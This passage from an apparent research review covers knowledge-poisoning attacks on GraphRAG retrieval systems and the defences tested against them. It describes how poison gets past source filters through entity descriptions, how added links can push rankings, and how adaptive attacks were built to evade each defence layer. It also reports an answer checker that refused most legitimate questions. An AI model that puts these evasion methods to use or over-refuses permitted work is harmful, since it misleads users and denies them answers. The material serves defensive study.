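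The number check had no measurable effect, since it changed accuracy by less than the variation between three identical runs without any defence. The graph attack makes false claims about where a rule applies, which no official number contradicts. Even after the software had removed a relation, the poisoned passages still reached the model. The check would have more to find in a text attack that plants wrong numbers, but the passages would still reach the model.

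### Poison that passes through descriptions

The filter works on passages, but LightRAG also gives the model descriptions of entities and relations. According to He, these descriptions carry no record of their source documents.

He tested what the filter does to honest documents by adding a genuine 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance and writing 20 questions that depend on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment and 16 with it indexed and approved. When the amendment was indexed but missing from the approved list, so that the filter should have blocked it, the system still answered 17 correctly. None of the amendment's passages had reached the model, but its wording had arrived in the descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where it could be traced.

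Poison got through the same way. With the source filter on, the attack still succeeded in 5 of 216 runs, and none of those answers cited a poisoned passage. He examined what the model had received in two similar cases from a later batch and found the false claim in the descriptions both times. This is the clearest evidence that building a graph can undo a defence, because an ordinary RAG system with the same filter would have no descriptions for the poison to pass through.

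The amendment got through nearly every time, while the poison rarely succeeded, probably because the amendment had less competition from the approved documents. Those documents could answer only 3 of the amendment questions, but they contained a true answer to every poisoned question, in passages the filter had just moved to the front. If this explanation is right, the filter protects established facts much better than new ones. A forged document about a subject that the approved collection barely covers could mislead the system even though the filter blocks all its passages.

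### Checking the chain one hop at a time

*Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) presents HoG-GRAG, which uses the graph's structure more directly. It runs between the search and the model that writes the answer. It splits a multi-hop question into ordered sub-questions and works through them, looking for inconsistencies that poisoning may have caused. Without changing the stored graph, it then removes the suspect entities and relations from the retrieved part and adds only as much missing evidence as the chain of sub-questions needs.

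For the question about the city, the sub-questions would be "Who owns Marlow Labs?" and "Where is that company based?" If an attacker has added Quill Holdings as an owner, the first sub-question has two answers, and the conflict is visible before the model combines either answer with anything else. Checking only the final answer could miss the conflict, because "Bergen" is a plausible city.

Noughabi and colleagues tested the HoG-GRAG defense on multi-hop question sets and several GraphRAG configurations, using poisoned text that adds false entities and relations to the graph. They report that it recovers much of the performance lost to the poisoning. This is the best sign so far that defenders as well as attackers can use the graph.

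The approach has two likely weak points. The first is that finding a conflict doesn't show which side is false, and GragPoison adds supporting relations and a reason to prefer its false one. A defence that removed the true relation would complete the attack. The second weak point is an edit that leaves no conflict. If someone has changed the only sentence naming Tarn Group as the owner, the first sub-question has one answer, and every later step is consistent with it. The extra steps also add work to every question, including those the poison doesn't affect.

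### Rankings that an attacker can push

Inspecting the selected facts can't reveal an attack that only adds links, because the facts are all genuine. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Fei and colleagues examine which ranking methods allow such attacks.

It considers rankings that score an item i for a question Q as

s(i) = g(c(i, Q), σ(i; G, Q)),

where c measures how well the item's content fits the question, σ depends on the structure of the graph G, and the score g rises with σ. The paper's "accumulability" criterion has two conditions, and such a ranking is open to the attack only if it meets both. First, added links must be able to redirect a substantial share of whatever decides the top k places, one that doesn't dwindle as the graph grows. Second, that share must be larger than the margin by which the right item holds its place.

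Personalised PageRank, which HippoRAG 2 uses, meets the first condition because the walker's time is a fixed total that new links can divert. Graphiti's ranking by distance from a central node doesn't. Text search has already chosen the candidates, and the distance can only reorder them within a fixed limit. Yet removing the structural part changed Graphiti's selection far more than HippoRAG 2's, with a loss of overlap of 0.63 against 0.24. Heavy use of the graph is therefore not what makes a ranking vulnerable. (Fei and colleagues concede that the 0.63 depends partly on their choice of central node.)

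They prove in general that if σ for each item depends only on that item's own sources, or if attackers can't move it by more than the right item's margin, and added links never lower it, the attack can't work. Their proof that the attack can work covers only PageRank and assumes that the attacker's links can outweigh the genuine ones somewhere on the route to the right passage. They checked this assumption on their own graphs.

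One step in that argument is weak. With five equally weighted starting points and a 0.5 chance of jumping back, a passage that is itself a starting point keeps 0.10 of the walker's time whatever the attacker does. A single starting point passes on 0.05. The paper's example treats 0.05 as the most that a wrong item can capture and concludes that such a passage is safe at any budget. The formal statement correctly gives 0.05 as the least it can capture. Links from all five starting points could bring one item about 0.25, so this bound doesn't show that such passages are safe.

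A later version of the paper reduces the criterion to two checks of a system's code. A ranking is exposed if added structure or a limit on space can decide which items get in, or if the structural part of the score can keep growing as someone adds links. The table shows seven of the ten rankings that Fei and colleagues classified.

| System | What decides the selection | Exposed? | Result of the test |
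|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | Personalised PageRank | Yes | Selections changed largely as predicted |
| Graphiti | Distance from a central node | No | 0 of 430 selections changed |
| Graphiti | Number of mentions | Yes | The right fact left the top ten on 83% of questions |
| Mem0, another memory system | Text similarity | No | No change |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global search | Leiden communities | Yes | Entities changed community in 94–98% of predicted cases |
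| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | Number of relations citing a passage | Yes | A wrong passage got in in 99.9% of predicted cases |
| LightRAG | Passages found through entities | No | 0 of 36 selections changed |

In Microsoft's local search, adding a single relation brought a wrong passage into the model's context on 63 per cent of questions. The researchers wrote that relation directly into the stored graph, which an attacker who can only add text could not do.

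### What this implies for ranking by degree

The ten rankings do not include ordering relations by combined degree, but the same two questions apply to that ordering. The token limit cuts off the end of the list, and each relation an attacker adds to an entity raises its degree by one, with no upper limit, so ranking by degree is vulnerable. If a false relation has a combined degree of d, and the last relation in its group that fits within the limit has D, the attacker must add more than D − d relations to rank the false one higher.

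Suppose the attacker adds a relation placing Tarn Group in Bergen, and Bergen has no other relations. The false relation has a combined degree of 5, against 45 for the true one with Oslo, so the attacker needs 41 more relations to outrank it. These need to be attached to Bergen, because a relation attached to Tarn Group would raise the true relation's combined degree by the same amount. Adding 41 relations takes a lot of text to change one answer, but they would also promote any other false relation involving Bergen.

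Microsoft's grouping limits the damage somewhat, because extra degree can't lift a relation with only one selected end above those with two.

The later version also gives a condition under which a ranking is safe. It assumes that a score is f(content) + g(structure), with g between 0 and g_max, and that content alone determines the candidates. Added links can change the top k only if g_max is at least as large as the gap in f between places k and k + 1. If those two items have content scores of 0.80 and 0.74, a structural bonus of at most 0.05 can't swap them.

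Capping the degree in Microsoft's ranking would not meet this condition. Degree is the only score used within each group, so there is no difference in content scores for the cap to stay below. The software would have to score how relevant each relation is to the question and use degree only as a small bonus. Liang and colleagues similarly suggest relying less on degree and ranking partly by how trustworthy the sources are.

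### Ignoring links from untrusted writers

AuthSelect, the defence in the June version, runs each question twice. The first run uses the whole graph, and the second applies the same ranking to a copy of the graph without links from unauthenticated writers. If the answers match, the system accepts the first. If they differ, it uses the second or asks for confirmation. In a test with a simulated payment ledger, the attack misdirected 28 of 499 payments without this defence and none with it, and the second run added only 2 to 3 per cent to the response time.

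The perfect result is largely due to the set-up. The researchers treated every link added after a clean starting point as unauthenticated, and those were exactly the attacker's links. A real shared memory also contains useful links from other people. In a small test with nine such cases, removing all of these links eliminated their entire benefit. In the later version's test on conversations between two people, removing the other writer's structure lowered the share of relevant passages found by 6.4 points.

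The later version therefore proposes a milder rule, under which a link affects another person's search only if it touches one of the link writer's own records. This rule prevented all the misdirected payments in the same test and did not reduce performance. On Graphiti, resubmitted facts had made 70 per cent of previously correct answers wrong. With a version of the rule that ignored other people's repetitions, one answer was wrong.

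An attacker can still draw the walker away by attaching many records of their own to the entities in the question. The new links take traffic in proportion to their weight. If the existing links at Marlow Labs have a total weight of 3, nine new records of weight 1 each would take three quarters of the traffic. The walker then returns from those records to Marlow Labs, so the attacker can't choose where it goes next. Fei and colleagues calculated that taking all the traffic would push the right passage out of the results on 9.7 per cent of questions. On about three quarters of those questions, one of the attacker's records would appear in the results, where a check on sources could catch it.

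These defences protect the choice among true facts but don't make it easier to recognise false text, which most of the attacks on GraphRAG consist of. In the June version, a check on the sources of cited facts lowered the harm from injected passages only from 21.2 to 15.4 per cent.

### Checking the answer

By default, Microsoft GraphRAG instructs the model to rely on the retrieved material. Liang and colleagues changed the instructions to let the model also use its own knowledge. GragPoison's success rate fell by 5.8 points on the medical dataset and by 0.9 to 2.2 points on the other three. The new instructions did not tell the model to check the retrieved facts against what it knew, so a firmer instruction might reduce the success rate further. But GragPoison dates its invented changes after the end of the model's training, so the model has no knowledge to check them against.

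They also tested whether poison makes answers unstable. The model answered each question three times from the same retrieved material, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a second model compared the reasoning in the three answers. This caught roughly a tenth of the successful attacks on geography and medicine and essentially none on cyber-security. It missed most attacks because a convincing false relation leads the model to the same wrong conclusion each time. The test also needs several extra model calls per question.

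He's answer check also failed, and did more damage. It lowered attack success to 4.6 per cent by refusing almost everything, and correct answers to clean questions fell from 89.7 to 15.4 per cent. In the main tests, it never found a sentence that the evidence contradicted, so every refusal came from a sentence it could not confirm. One such sentence is enough to withhold an answer, so long answers are more likely to be withheld. If the checker confirmed a correct sentence 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 26 per cent of correct six-sentence answers would pass.

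All three layers together brought attack success to zero, but the system refused 79.6 per cent of poisoned questions and answered only 16.7 per cent correctly. A system with no defence answered 42.1 per cent correctly. He therefore argues that nobody should report a low attack success rate without the refusal rate.

A better checker would refuse less often but would still compare the answer with poisoned evidence. With the source filter off, He's checker gave wrong answers higher confidence scores than right ones (AUC 0.21), because the poisoned passages supported the wrong answers.

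### Attackers who know the defence

The weak defences in the papers by Liang and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues failed against attackers who made no special effort to evade them, so they could only have done worse against better-informed attackers. The stronger defences need to be tested against better-informed attackers.

He wrote a version of the graph attack for each of his layers. One improved its similarity and outlier scores to get past the source filter, another moved the false value to a quantity missing from the table of official numbers, and the last put each false conclusion next to a sentence that supported it. With all the layers on, none of these versions succeeded more often than the ordinary attack. This is little evidence about the other layers, because the source filter had again removed every poisoned passage before they could act. With only the answer check on, the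 version designed to evade it got 17 of 213 answers past the refusals, against 5 for the ordinary attack. But the version designed for the source filter, which was off, got 18 through, so designing the attack to evade the answer check doesn't explain the gain.

In a harder test of AuthSelect by Fei and colleagues, attackers who added links without a source caused harm in only 1.9 per cent of cases. Those who forged authenticated links caused harm in 20 per cent, but checking the cited facts could detect it every time. Against the later rule, an attacker who searched for the best places to attach up to 1,024 records pushed out the right passage, with none of those records showing, on at most 9.5 per cent of questions.

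The attackers in He's tests never tried the two most obvious ways around the source filter. The first is to get a forged amendment onto the approved list, which would give it the same trust score as a genuine one. Whether this works depends more on the staff and procedures that admit documents than on software, and He recommends authenticating and logging every document before indexing. The second is to write poison for the descriptions, on subjects that the approved documents barely cover. He's amendment questions already provide most of what a test of this second method would need. Replacing the genuine amendment with a forged one that isn't on the approved list would show how often the filter fails when no approved text contradicts the poison.
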